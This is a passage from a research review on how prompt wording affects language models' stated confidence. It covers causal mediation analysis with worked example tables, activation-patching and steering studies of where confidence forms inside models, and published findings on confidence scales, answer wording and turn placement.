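The answer is a convenient mediator because it is text, which a researcher can read, copy and replace. Most experiments, however, don't hold it fixed. Kim and Kang observe that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored, so their measurements mix the prompt's direct effect on confidence with its indirect effect through the answer. The trivia study by Meyer and colleagues is an exception because it held the answers fixed, so the decisions that flipped were due to a direct effect.

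To separate the routes for "seasoned", one can proceed as follows:

1. Run both prompts many times and save every answer word for word.
2. Give the model the "seasoned" prompt together with the start of a reply, such as "The Nile,", taken from a "trainee" run. Let it write only the number. Repeat this with all the "trainee" answers.
3. Do the same with the "trainee" prompt and the "seasoned" answers.
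4. As a check, paste each prompt's answers back into the prompt they came from.

This gives four averages:

| | Answers from "trainee" runs | Answers from "seasoned" runs |
|---|---|---|
| "trainee" prompt | 79 | 73 |
| "seasoned" prompt | 89 | 83 |

The direct effect is the change down the left column, 89 − 79 = +10. The indirect effect is the change across the top row, 73 − 79 = −6. The total effect is the change along the diagonal, 83 − 79 = +4.

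*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2006) describes the natural direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator is still drawn at random from its baseline distribution. Pasting a random sample of "trainee" answers does this, so we don't need to know what a particular "seasoned" run would have answered if the prompt had said "trainee". If there are only a few possible answers, it is more efficient to paste each one equally often and then weight the results by how often each answer occurs in "trainee" runs. For example, only 10 in 100 "trainee" runs name the Amazon, but we can paste "The Amazon," 100 times and get 100 confidence numbers for it.

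The check in step 4 matters because pasting in an answer can itself change the stated confidence. Kim and Kang placed answers after the label "Guess:" in the model's reply and had the model write only the probability. When they gave a model its own answer back, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2 points out of 100. That change is small, but it is half of the total effect in our example, so it is best to compare runs with pasted answers to each other rather than to the original runs.

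The measured direct effect also depends on whether the pasted answer goes in the user's turn of the conversation or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions and asked for their confidence in each option. They put the option either in the model's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's turn. Confidence stated as a percentage was on average 18 points higher when the option was in the model's turn, and the gap ranged from 1.5 to 35 points across models. In our experiment, pasting the "trainee" answers into the user's turn might lower the average from 89 to 71, which would change the apparent direct effect from +10 to −8.

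The answers should also keep their exact wording. Kim and Kang found that confidence in a correct answer depends on how the answer is written, so shortening "The Nile River" to "Nile" could itself change the confidence. The method also requires the model to give its answer before its confidence. Otherwise, the answer cannot be a mediator, because the model has not yet written it when it states its confidence.

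### When direct and indirect effects interact

In the example so far, "seasoned" adds 10 points whichever river the model names. Suppose instead that it adds 10 points for the Nile and nothing for the Amazon, so that confidence in the Amazon is 70 under both prompts. The four averages become:

| | Answers from "trainee" runs | Answers from "seasoned" runs |
|---|---|---|
| "trainee" prompt | 79 | 73 |
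| "seasoned" prompt | 88 | 76 |

The natural direct effect is now +9 and the natural indirect effect is still −6. They add up to +3, but the total effect is 76 − 79 = −3. The 6-point gap is due to an interaction. "Seasoned" raises confidence by 10 points, but only when the model names the Nile, and it also makes the model name the Nile in 60 percentage points fewer of its replies. This makes the average boost $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points smaller than the natural direct effect.

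Pearl gives an equation that holds with or without an interaction. The total effect equals the direct effect of going from $x^*$ to $x$ minus the indirect effect of going back from $x$ to $x^*$. Going back means keeping the "seasoned" prompt and switching to the "trainee" answers, which raises the average from 76 to 88, an indirect effect of 12. The equation then gives $9 - 12 = -3$, which is the correct total effect.

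The effect that passes through the answer is either −6 or −12, depending on how it is defined. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, explains that the natural indirect effect (−6) is what the mediator would transmit if the outcome could respond to nothing else. The total effect minus the natural direct effect (−12) is what would disappear if the mediator could not respond to the treatment. The two are equal when there is no interaction. Some researchers define the indirect effect as this remainder, which guarantees that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total but hides the interaction. A statement such as "half of the effect passes through the answer" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper also gives the definition. Publishing all four averages lets readers calculate whichever version they need.

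The controlled direct effects would show the interaction, because they are +10 for the Nile and 0 for the Amazon. With thousands of possible answers, there would be too many effects to list, but one could still compare groups, such as right and wrong answers.

### Activations as mediators

A mediator can also be inside the model. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models to study gender bias. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx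 92.6$.

Their mediators were neurons, each of which contributes one number to the model's activations. For the direct effect, they ran the model on "The man said that" but held a neuron at its value for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they ran it on "The nurse said that" but set the neuron to its value for "man". This repeats the pasting experiment with a neuron's value in place of the answer.

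In other prompts they changed "she" to "he" and used attention heads as mediators. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 of them, and intervening on 10 had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects for the heads roughly added up to the total effect, which the researchers found surprising in such a nonlinear system. The neurons, however, interacted strongly. In the same model, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, so testing mediators one at a time can miss nearly all of their combined effect.

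Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the approach to sums. They gave a model two questions that differed only in the numbers, saved the activations from one run and inserted them, one component at a time, into the other. Let $r$ be the result of the question that supplied the activation and $r'$ the result of the question that received it. If $P$ is a probability before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it, their indirect effect is

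$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

For example, if the swap doubles the probability of $r$ and halves that of $r'$, the effect is 1. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, some of the largest effects came from components around layer 20 at the last token of the question.

Did those components carry the result, or just the numbers in the question? To find out, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that had different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect around layer 20 fell sharply, which suggests that these components do carry the result. The same trick would work for stated confidence. A researcher who suspects that an activation carries confidence could swap it between two prompts with different answers but equal confidence, and should then see little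 change in the number. (Activations just after the answer are the mediators in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*.)

The size of the indirect effect depends on the choice of mediator. If Vig and colleagues set all the neurons to their values for "man", the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero by definition. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a good mediator should involve as little of the model as possible, work for a wide range of inputs, explain the behaviour in question and little else, and stay faithful to what the original model does. The paper excludes the whole network as a trivial mediator because it explains everything without being informative. Similarly, if the mediator were the answer plus the first digit of the confidence number, nearly all of the word's effect on confidence would be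 indirect, but we would know no more about how the word produces that effect.

### Two meanings of "causal mediation analysis"

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to measure the indirect effect through that activation. This is only one part of causal mediation analysis, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write "Activation Patching (also known as causal mediation analysis)". Stolfo and colleagues, for example, report indirect effects but no direct ones, so their results show which components matter more than others but not how much of the total effect bypasses them.

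Papers also use different names for the same effect. Suppose we copy an activation from the "seasoned" run into the "trainee" run and the confidence rises by 3 points. Under Pearl's definitions, those 3 points are an indirect effect of the word through the activation. Kramár and colleagues would call them the total effect of the *activation*, which they divide further according to whether it passes through later parts of the model. The reader therefore has to check whether a paper treats the word or the activation as the cause.

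Mueller and colleagues list averages over many inputs, random noise and zero as alternatives to patching in a value from another prompt. Setting an activation to zero can show that the model needs it, but not that any word acts through it, because perhaps no word would bring it to zero.

Effect sizes are also difficult to compare between papers. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use different measures with no absolute scale, so they can rank effects within a study but cannot say, for instance, whether one model is more biased than another. Effects on stated confidence are easier to interpret because they can be given in points on a 0–100 scale, although models do not all use the scale in the same way.

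### Can a total effect be smaller than a direct one?

A direct effect can be larger than the total effect, even though it is part of it. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) reported this result in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, which tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar", but "I have some brown sugar" does not follow from "I have some sugar", so the correct judgement depends on a logical property of the words around "sugar".

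To measure the total effect, they replaced the surrounding words with others that reversed the correct judgement. To measure the direct effect of wording, they used replacements that preserved the logical property and therefore the correct judgement. For one widely used model, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which they attributed to sampling error because they had drawn the two sets of replacements independently.

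A direct effect can be larger than the total effect when the indirect effect has the opposite sign. This is why "seasoned" has a total effect of +4 and a direct effect of +10. Kramár and colleagues found components inside a model whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, for the same reason. In the sentence experiment, however, the two effects come from different edits. One set of replacements changed the logical property and the other did not, so the second effect is not part of the first, and subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless number. The two effects are still useful as separate measures of how often a model responds to changes that should matter and to changes that shouldn't.

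The 2023 paper's formula for the total effect can also miss changes that cancel out, because it subtracts the average judgement before the replacement from the average after it. If a perfect model judges a set of sentences in which half of the replacements turn a "yes" into a "no" and half do the opposite, every judgement changes but the average stays the same, so the total effect is zero. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, defines the effect as the share of judgements that change, which would be 100% in this example.

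That is a better measure of sensitivity, but the scores for separate routes need not add up to the total. If an edit flips a judgement by one route and flips it back by another, each route alone scores 100% and the total is 0%. DBSA's distances have the same limitation because they are never negative. Dividing a word's effect on confidence between routes requires signed differences, calculated separately for each question so that rises on some questions don't cancel out falls on others.

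### Assumptions, and how hidden reasoning breaks them

Natural direct and indirect effects are hard to estimate in studies of people. Pearl uses the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, we would have to give each patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. Once a patient has taken the drug, we can't find out what that amount would have been. James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed this out in 1992, and according to Pearl's 2014 article, researchers then abandoned natural effects for nine years.

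Researchers returned to these effects when Pearl showed that they can be estimated under certain assumptions. In the simplest version, no two of the treatment, mediator and outcome may share a common cause, unless the researcher measures it and adjusts for it. Randomizing the drug rules out common causes of the treatment and either of the other two. It does not rule out common causes of the mediator and outcome, because sicker patients may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly. The treatment also must not cause anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that this last condition is necessary in most settings.

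A model that writes its answer and then immediately its confidence meets these conditions almost automatically. The experimenter chooses the prompt. Given the prompt, the answer depends only on the random draw of its tokens, and the program makes a fresh draw for the confidence number. The model's activations influence both, but the text fully determines them, so they cannot link the two draws. The probabilities for the number are therefore the same whether the model wrote "Nile" or someone pasted it into the same place. If every answer occurs often enough under both prompts, the experimenter can group the original runs by answer and apply the formulas without pasting in answers.

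Hidden reasoning can violate the last condition, which forbids anything that the treatment causes and that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Many models write a long text before they answer, and their owners may not show it to the user. Suppose this reasoning sometimes mentions that geographers disagree about the length of the Amazon. When it does, the model answers "The Nile, 60", and when it does not, "The Nile, 95". The reasoning changes the confidence even though the answer is the same, and it also affects which river the model chooses. If "seasoned" makes the model mention the disagreement more often, the condition fails.

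Pasting in the answer doesn't let us measure the natural direct effect of "seasoned", which requires the answers the model would give under "trainee" and the confidence it would state under "seasoned". The reasoning would have to be the "trainee" version to produce the answer and the "seasoned" version to produce the confidence, and one run cannot contain both. If we paste only "The Nile", the model states its confidence with no reasoning, or with new reasoning about an answer it did not reach itself. Comparing the two words then gives a controlled direct effect for supplied answers, which is well defined but may differ greatly from the effect when the model reasons its own way to an answer.

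We can still estimate the total effect, because that requires only setting the prompt and reading the stated confidence. When the reasoning is visible, a researcher can also paste in both the reasoning and the answer and treat them as a single mediator, or study the reasoning as a separate mediator.

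## Which parts of a prompt have been shown to change stated confidence?

No study seems to have applied the full word-by-word procedure, with repeated sampling, to stated confidence. Existing experiments edit larger pieces of the prompt, such as the scale, an instruction or the answer to be rated, and several run each prompt only once per question. In these experiments, stated confidence changed a lot depending on how researchers asked for the number and presented the answer, but surprisingly little depending on whether the answer was right.

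### The request for confidence

In *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, Xia (2026) tested how much stated confidence depends on the wording of the request. Nine models, including GPT-4o, answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Xia then asked for their confidence in seven ways. The requests differed in the scale (0–1, 0–10 or 0–100%) or the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), or they asked for a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number. The answers stayed the same, and Xia converted all the confidence ratings to a common scale.

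Of the thesis's five ways of estimating confidence, stated confidence varied the most. In one example, GPT-4o correctly named Kiki as the frog in the children's series *Hector's House*. Its stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the request, with an average of 70%. If that average includes all seven replies, the five other than the lowest and highest averaged about 78%, so the 5% reply accounts for most of the spread. Mistral-123B's confidence in a wrong answer about a television dancing contest varied much less, from 80% to 100%.

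The comparison with the other methods was slightly uneven, because Xia tested those by rewording the instruction to *answer*. In a later version, Xia and colleagues did the same for stated confidence, giving 11 models ten wordings such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence barely moved. Across wordings that led to equivalent answers, its standard deviation averaged 1 point out of 100 on science questions and 2 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The instability in the thesis therefore seems to come from the request for confidence, not from every instruction in the prompt. However, these were ordinary rewordings, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that small adversarial changes of wording can cut average stated confidence by up to 30%.

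Xia looked in the training data for a reason why the request matters so much. For each stated confidence, a program retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request and the number. It then estimated how strongly each text had influenced the number. OLMo2-13B, an open model, scored 0.78 on a measure where values below 1 mean that the texts resembling the request had more influence. The most influential text for one of its replies was documentation for speech-recognition software that mentioned a "confidence between 0.0 and 1.0". The smaller OLMo2-7B scored 1.42, so the influence of texts resembling the request can't be the whole explanation.

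### The scale

Dai and Wang edited only the confidence scale. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. They changed the numbers at the ends of the scale, but the request always described the lower end as no confidence and the upper end as absolute certainty.

The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. On the 0–100 scale, 94% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, and on a scale from 0 to 73, 77% still were. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies were clearly outside that range, as were 21% of the replies from Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model.

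When Dai and Wang raised the lower end from 0 to 60, the models kept writing numbers near the top. This changes what the numbers mean. A reply of 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 is 95% of the way up, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it is only

$$\frac{95-60}{100-60} = 87.5\%$$

of the way up. A model that writes 95 in both cases has therefore stated two different levels of confidence. The numbers also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about correctness, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

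Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. Compared with a 0–100 scale, it reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05, and the other five models improved too. Much of this gain may come from how replies are sorted into bins to calculate calibration error. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of replies. A measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't use bins, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

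### Cues of authority and doubt

The word "seasoned" in "You are a seasoned geographer" signals authority. Dai and Wang tested a related cue by telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster. The role made almost no difference to how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. But they chose that measure because it doesn't depend on the general level of confidence, so the role could have raised or lowered most of the model's stated confidence levels without affecting the result.

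*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) studied cues of doubt. It measured confidence by whether a model kept its answer when a follow-up message asked it to think again. The wording of that message mattered. After a simple request to rethink, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo readily gave up even answers with a token probability of around 0.9. Another version of the message was meant to convey that nothing was wrong with the answer. Stated confidence would not have revealed how easily the models changed their minds, because on one task, about logical fallacies, every confidence score was 100. (Expressions of doubt in a model's own reasoning, such as "make mistake", can lower its stated confidence, according to *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026).)

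Who appears to have given the answer is a much stronger cue. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an 18-point gap in confidence between options in the model's turn and options in the user's turn. The gap widened to 27 points when the models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They therefore suggest moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. When models stated confidence as percentages, this reduced calibration error by 0.18 on average.

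The benefit is probably smaller in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were correct, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Normally a model rates only the answer it has chosen. In their tests, 58% to 83% of the chosen answers were correct, depending on the model, so there would be less overconfidence to remove.

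### The answer being rated

Changing the answer from right to wrong should change a model's stated confidence more than any rewording does. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They gave the models both the questions and the answers to rate. The questions came from four datasets: 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions, 817 questions about common misconceptions, and 1,155 exam questions from four subjects.

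They compared confidence in different answers to the same question:

| Answer with the higher confidence | Compared with | Pairs | Difference in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in its standard wording | The same answer in another accepted wording | 5,000 | 11.4 |
| Correct answer | Another model's wrong answer | 12,540 | 5.6 |
| The model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | 9,359 | 4.4 |
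| The model's own wrong answer | Correct answer | 9,359 | 0.8 |

Stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. In 46% of pairs the model gave both answers the same number, and in 22% it gave the wrong answer a higher one. The models also stated slightly higher confidence in their own wrong answers than in the correct ones. The prompts didn't identify which answers were the model's own, so whatever led a model to produce a wrong answer may also have raised its confidence in that answer.

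The wording of a correct answer affected stated confidence more than its correctness did. Only the trivia dataset lists several accepted wordings, so the two effects can be compared fairly only there. In that dataset, stated confidence was 7.4 points higher for a correct answer in its standard wording than for a plausible wrong answer, but switching to the first alternative wording on the list lowered it by 11.4 points. In that wording, the correct answer received 1.9 points *less* than the wrong one. Familiarity with the standard wording may explain this. When a model answered correctly by itself, it used the standard wording 77% of the time and the first alternative 18% of the time. The effect of wording ranged from 3 points for Llama-3-8B to 22.5 for Qwen3.5-9B.

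The small gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and Kang took the plausible wrong answers from other models' mistakes, so these questions were hard, and the tested models had answered only 24% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know the answer can't be expected to tell a right one from a plausible wrong one, but it should give both low confidence. The models gave the plausible wrong answers an average confidence of 76%.

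When Kim and Kang supplied an obviously wrong answer, taken from a different question, the models' average confidence fell to 18%. Confidence may have fallen because the answer was false and not just because it was the wrong kind of answer, since the models could often answer these questions correctly. Kim and Kang used mismatched answers only where no other model had supplied a suitable wrong one. Those were mostly easy questions, and the models had answered 77% of them correctly.

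Xia's thesis similarly concluded that larger models' stated confidence is unstable when the request changes but insensitive when the meaning of the answer changes. Asked what an egg cell leaves shortly before fertilization, GPT-4o gave 90% confidence to "ovary", however that answer was written, and 95% to "Fallopian tube", which is wrong. Mistral-123B gave between 85% and 95% to five wrong genres for *Amen*, a situation comedy, ranging from R&B to reggae. Equally wrong answers deserve equal confidence, but these numbers should have been low.

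Xia and colleagues later measured this insensitivity in 11 models. They sampled ten answers per question and tested whether a model's confidence varied more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. It did, but only by an average of 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA. Even these small differences may make the models look better than they are, because the measure ignores which answer got the higher confidence. GPT-4o's 5 extra points for "Fallopian tube" count as sensitivity to meaning, although that answer is wrong.

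### Effects on token probability

Most of Kim and Kang's paper is about token probability. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and calculated how likely the model was to write that answer after different prompts. They built up the prompt in stages, always with the label "Guess:" at the start of the reply. The results are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset:

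| Prompt before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| With a template for the reply | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| With a request for a probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The instruction to give a short guess had the largest effect. Without it, a model might begin "The longest river in the world is", so a low probability of starting with "The Nile" does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the answer. Asking for a probability raised the token probability of the answer but did not make token probability better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

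The prompt can change which measure of confidence is better. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.70, did better than token probability measured after the question alone but worse than token probability measured after the full prompt. When Kim and Kang compared the full prompt with an even barer one, the better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

Kim and Kang deliberately held the stated confidence fixed, so none of this shows that the prompt changed it. Their results do show that the effect of one edit can depend on the others. Changing the label from "Answer:" to "Guess:" raised the AUROC of token probability by 0.06 when the prompt was the question alone, but had almost no effect when the prompt asked for a short guess. The effect of a single word on stated confidence may also depend on the rest of the prompt.

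### What a complete experiment would combine

Outside the published papers, the closest thing to the full procedure is a LessWrong forum post, *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*. Its author resampled from individual tokens in reasoning text rather than a prompt, and looked at the model's final output instead of its stated confidence. The author describes it as a few examples without rigorous findings.

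Together, the existing studies contain all the necessary parts:

| Study | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rauba and colleagues (DBSA) | Replacement of each word, 40 runs per prompt and a test against chance | Stated confidence as the outcome |
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues (ZIP) | Edits to each word, averaged over many questions | Stated confidence as the outcome |
| Xia | Stated confidence under reworded requests, including changes of one key word | Repeated runs |
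| Dai and Wang | Stated confidence on thousands of questions with only the scale changed | Word-by-word edits |
| Kim and Kang | Stated confidence in answers chosen by the experimenter | Repeated runs and edits to the request |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Stated confidence in the same answer from two apparent sources | Word-by-word edits |

Xia, like Kim and Kang, took each model's most probable reply once per question. Averaging these replies over thousands of questions can reveal a real effect, but the reply to a single question can exaggerate one. When GPT-4o's stated confidence fell to 5% for Kiki the frog, a high number may have been almost as probable.

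Repeated sampling would settle this. A researcher could paste "Kiki" into the reply, as Kim and Kang did with their answers, and then run two requests a few hundred times each, one with "probability" and one with "certainty". To complete the procedure, the researcher would do the same for every word of the request.

### Which effects are legitimate?

An edit to a prompt should change a model's confidence if it changes the evidence that the answer is right, but not if it changes only the wording. This applies to the edit's direct effect on confidence, because a change of answer can also justify a change in confidence.

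By this standard, the fall to 18% for mismatched answers is legitimate. So is the higher confidence in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones, though the difference is only 5.6 points. The effects of changing the scale or the key word are mostly illegitimate. Some change is unavoidable, because a scale from 0 to 5 has no equivalent of 95%, and "certainty" may suggest a stricter standard than "probability". But neither reason could justify giving both 5% and 95% in the frog example.

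The effect of an answer's wording is harder to judge. Both wordings are correct according to the dataset, but an unusual one might leave doubt about whether it refers to the same thing. A small drop in confidence would therefore be reasonable, but not one that leaves the correct answer below a wrong one.

Most of the 18-point gap in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looks illegitimate. The model could see the whole question whether an option appeared in its own turn or the user's, so it had the same information for working out which option was right. A model could be justified in trusting an answer more because it chose that answer. If it gets 80% of questions right and knows nothing about the user, its choice is evidence. But this doesn't justify most of the gap, because the model had not chosen most of the options in its turn.

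Whether a cue of doubt should lower a model's confidence depends on who sends it and when. If a teacher says "think again" only after a mistake, confidence should fall, because the request is evidence of a mistake. The same message carries no information about the answer if a program sends it after every answer. The model can't always tell these situations apart, so an experimenter who wants to call the drop in confidence an error should say in the prompt that the message follows right and wrong answers alike.

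The word "seasoned" should have no direct effect on stated confidence, because it is not evidence about rivers. Finding no direct effect would not prove the confidence sound, since a model that wrote 95 after every answer would also show none. The experiment should therefore include an edit that ought to change the confidence, such as replacing "The Nile" with "The Thames".

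## Where inside the model is stated confidence formed, and what does it track?

A word in the prompt can change the stated confidence only by changing the model's activations. With an open model, researchers can alter one of these activations during a run without changing the text, then measure the effect on the stated confidence. With such experiments on several models, they have found information about confidence at the line break after the answer, before any request for confidence. It is harder to tell whether this information is a judgement of the answer or something simpler, such as familiarity.

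### Computed on request or in advance?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compares two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence when it states it, by reprocessing the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes its confidence automatically as it finishes the answer, stores the result and retrieves it later.

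The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The prompt gives a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break (the newline token), then instructions to choose one of ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:", and the model writes its phrase after the colon.

The order of the tokens matters because a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the newline, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for confidence. If altering the newline's activation raises or lowers stated confidence, that activation must already have contained information about confidence. An effect at the final colon is much weaker evidence, since both hypotheses predict one. The main control was the token right after the newline. The researchers also varied the layer. Gemma 3 27B updates each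 token's activation in 62 successive layers, so they could see the order in which the information appears at different tokens.

### Five interventions on the newline

The first intervention was *steering*, which adds the same set of numbers to an activation in every run. The researchers computed these numbers by averaging the activations for 25 correct answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance". Adding the difference at the newline raised stated confidence on new questions, and subtracting it lowered confidence. The effect was largest at layers 21–25 for the newline and layers 30–35 for the final colon, as expected if the model stores confidence first and retrieves it later. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the colon before the answer.

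The researchers used *activation patching* to test whether the newline's activation is enough to produce confidence. On 200 questions with high stated confidence, they overwrote the answer's tokens with averages from other questions to remove information about the answer. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored one activation from the intact run. At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. If confidence had fallen from 95 to 5, restoring the newline would raise it to about 27.

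The researchers used *noising* to test whether stated confidence depends on the newline. They replaced the newline's activation at one layer with an average over confident and unconfident runs. This disrupted the stated confidence only partly, so other layers or tokens must also carry some of the information.

The researchers swapped newline activations between questions to test whether the newline holds the answer itself rather than the confidence in it. Moving an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text stayed the same. Swaps between questions of equal confidence did not have this effect. This doesn't quite rule out the alternative, because the moved activation might carry the other question and answer, from which later layers could work out the confidence. Steering makes that less likely, since the same numbers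 worked for every question.

Finally, the researchers *blocked* particular tokens from drawing on others. For this they used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked link | Replies whose confidence changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | |
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | |
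| Final colon to the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The information seems to travel from the answer to the newline and from there to the final colon. The paper concludes that this rules out just-in-time computation. The final colon does barely draw on the answer directly, but most replies did not change under any of these blocks, and the results with the full prompt are less clear. With that prompt, blocking the final colon from the newline had no effect, probably because the information could also pass through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Blocking every later token from the answer changed 70% of replies, and exempting only the newline reduced this to 40%. So a good part of the information takes other routes, some of it possibly through the instructions, which come after the request. The researchers call cached retrieval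 the dominant pathway but not the only one.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, with a 0–100 scale and on mathematical problems. On multiple-choice exam questions, the swap effect was not statistically significant.

### A place of storage is not a source

The newline's activation matters because it collects information from the answer, even though a newline has no meaning that could bear on the length of a river. Editing the text one token at a time might well show that deleting the newline changes nothing, because the next token can collect the same information. Activation patching would rank the same newline near the top. This is a prediction, since no study has run both tests on one prompt.

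The two rankings would not contradict each other, because they measure different effects. A text edit shows what the model would do if the prompt were different at that point, and the model recomputes every later activation. An activation edit shows how the information at that token and layer affects the output, wherever that information came from. A token can therefore rank high under activation edits because it passes on information from earlier tokens.

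To learn how "seasoned" raises confidence, we would need to edit both the prompt and the model's activations. The DeepMind researchers did not test paraphrases or personas, but they note that such wording could change what the model stores at the newline or how the final colon turns the stored information into a phrase. We could separate these effects by fixing the answer at "The Nile" and copying the newline's activation from a "seasoned" run into a "trainee" run. In the earlier invented example, "seasoned" raised confidence by 10 points with the answer held fixed. If the copied activation raised it by 7, the newline at that layer would carry 7 of the 10 points and, without an interaction, the other 3 would bypass it.

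### Is it more than token probability?

The DeepMind team tested whether stated confidence reflects only how easily the model produced the answer, using six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. Together these explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activation explained a further 38%. Interventions at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on confidence. The team concluded that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

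This goes beyond what the variance figures show, because the information added at the newline may not concern correctness. Token probability was slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71), even though it explains little of the variance in stated confidence. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. The model rated each answer once right after giving it, with the instructions at the start of the prompt, and once when shown it again, with the instructions at the end. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63.

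*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for self-evaluation. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers, asked whether each was correct, and then had it answer again. The model judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. Among the wrong answers, token probability could not predict which ones it would judge wrong (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence could (0.74), and the newline's activation did better still. The newline's activation also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence and token probabilities together did no better than chance. The model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain why some second answers were better.

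### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* examines wrong answers from two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and kept every other token the same. A model that judged correctness well would then state higher confidence. In some cases confidence fell sharply instead, and the researchers used these cases to trace the components responsible.

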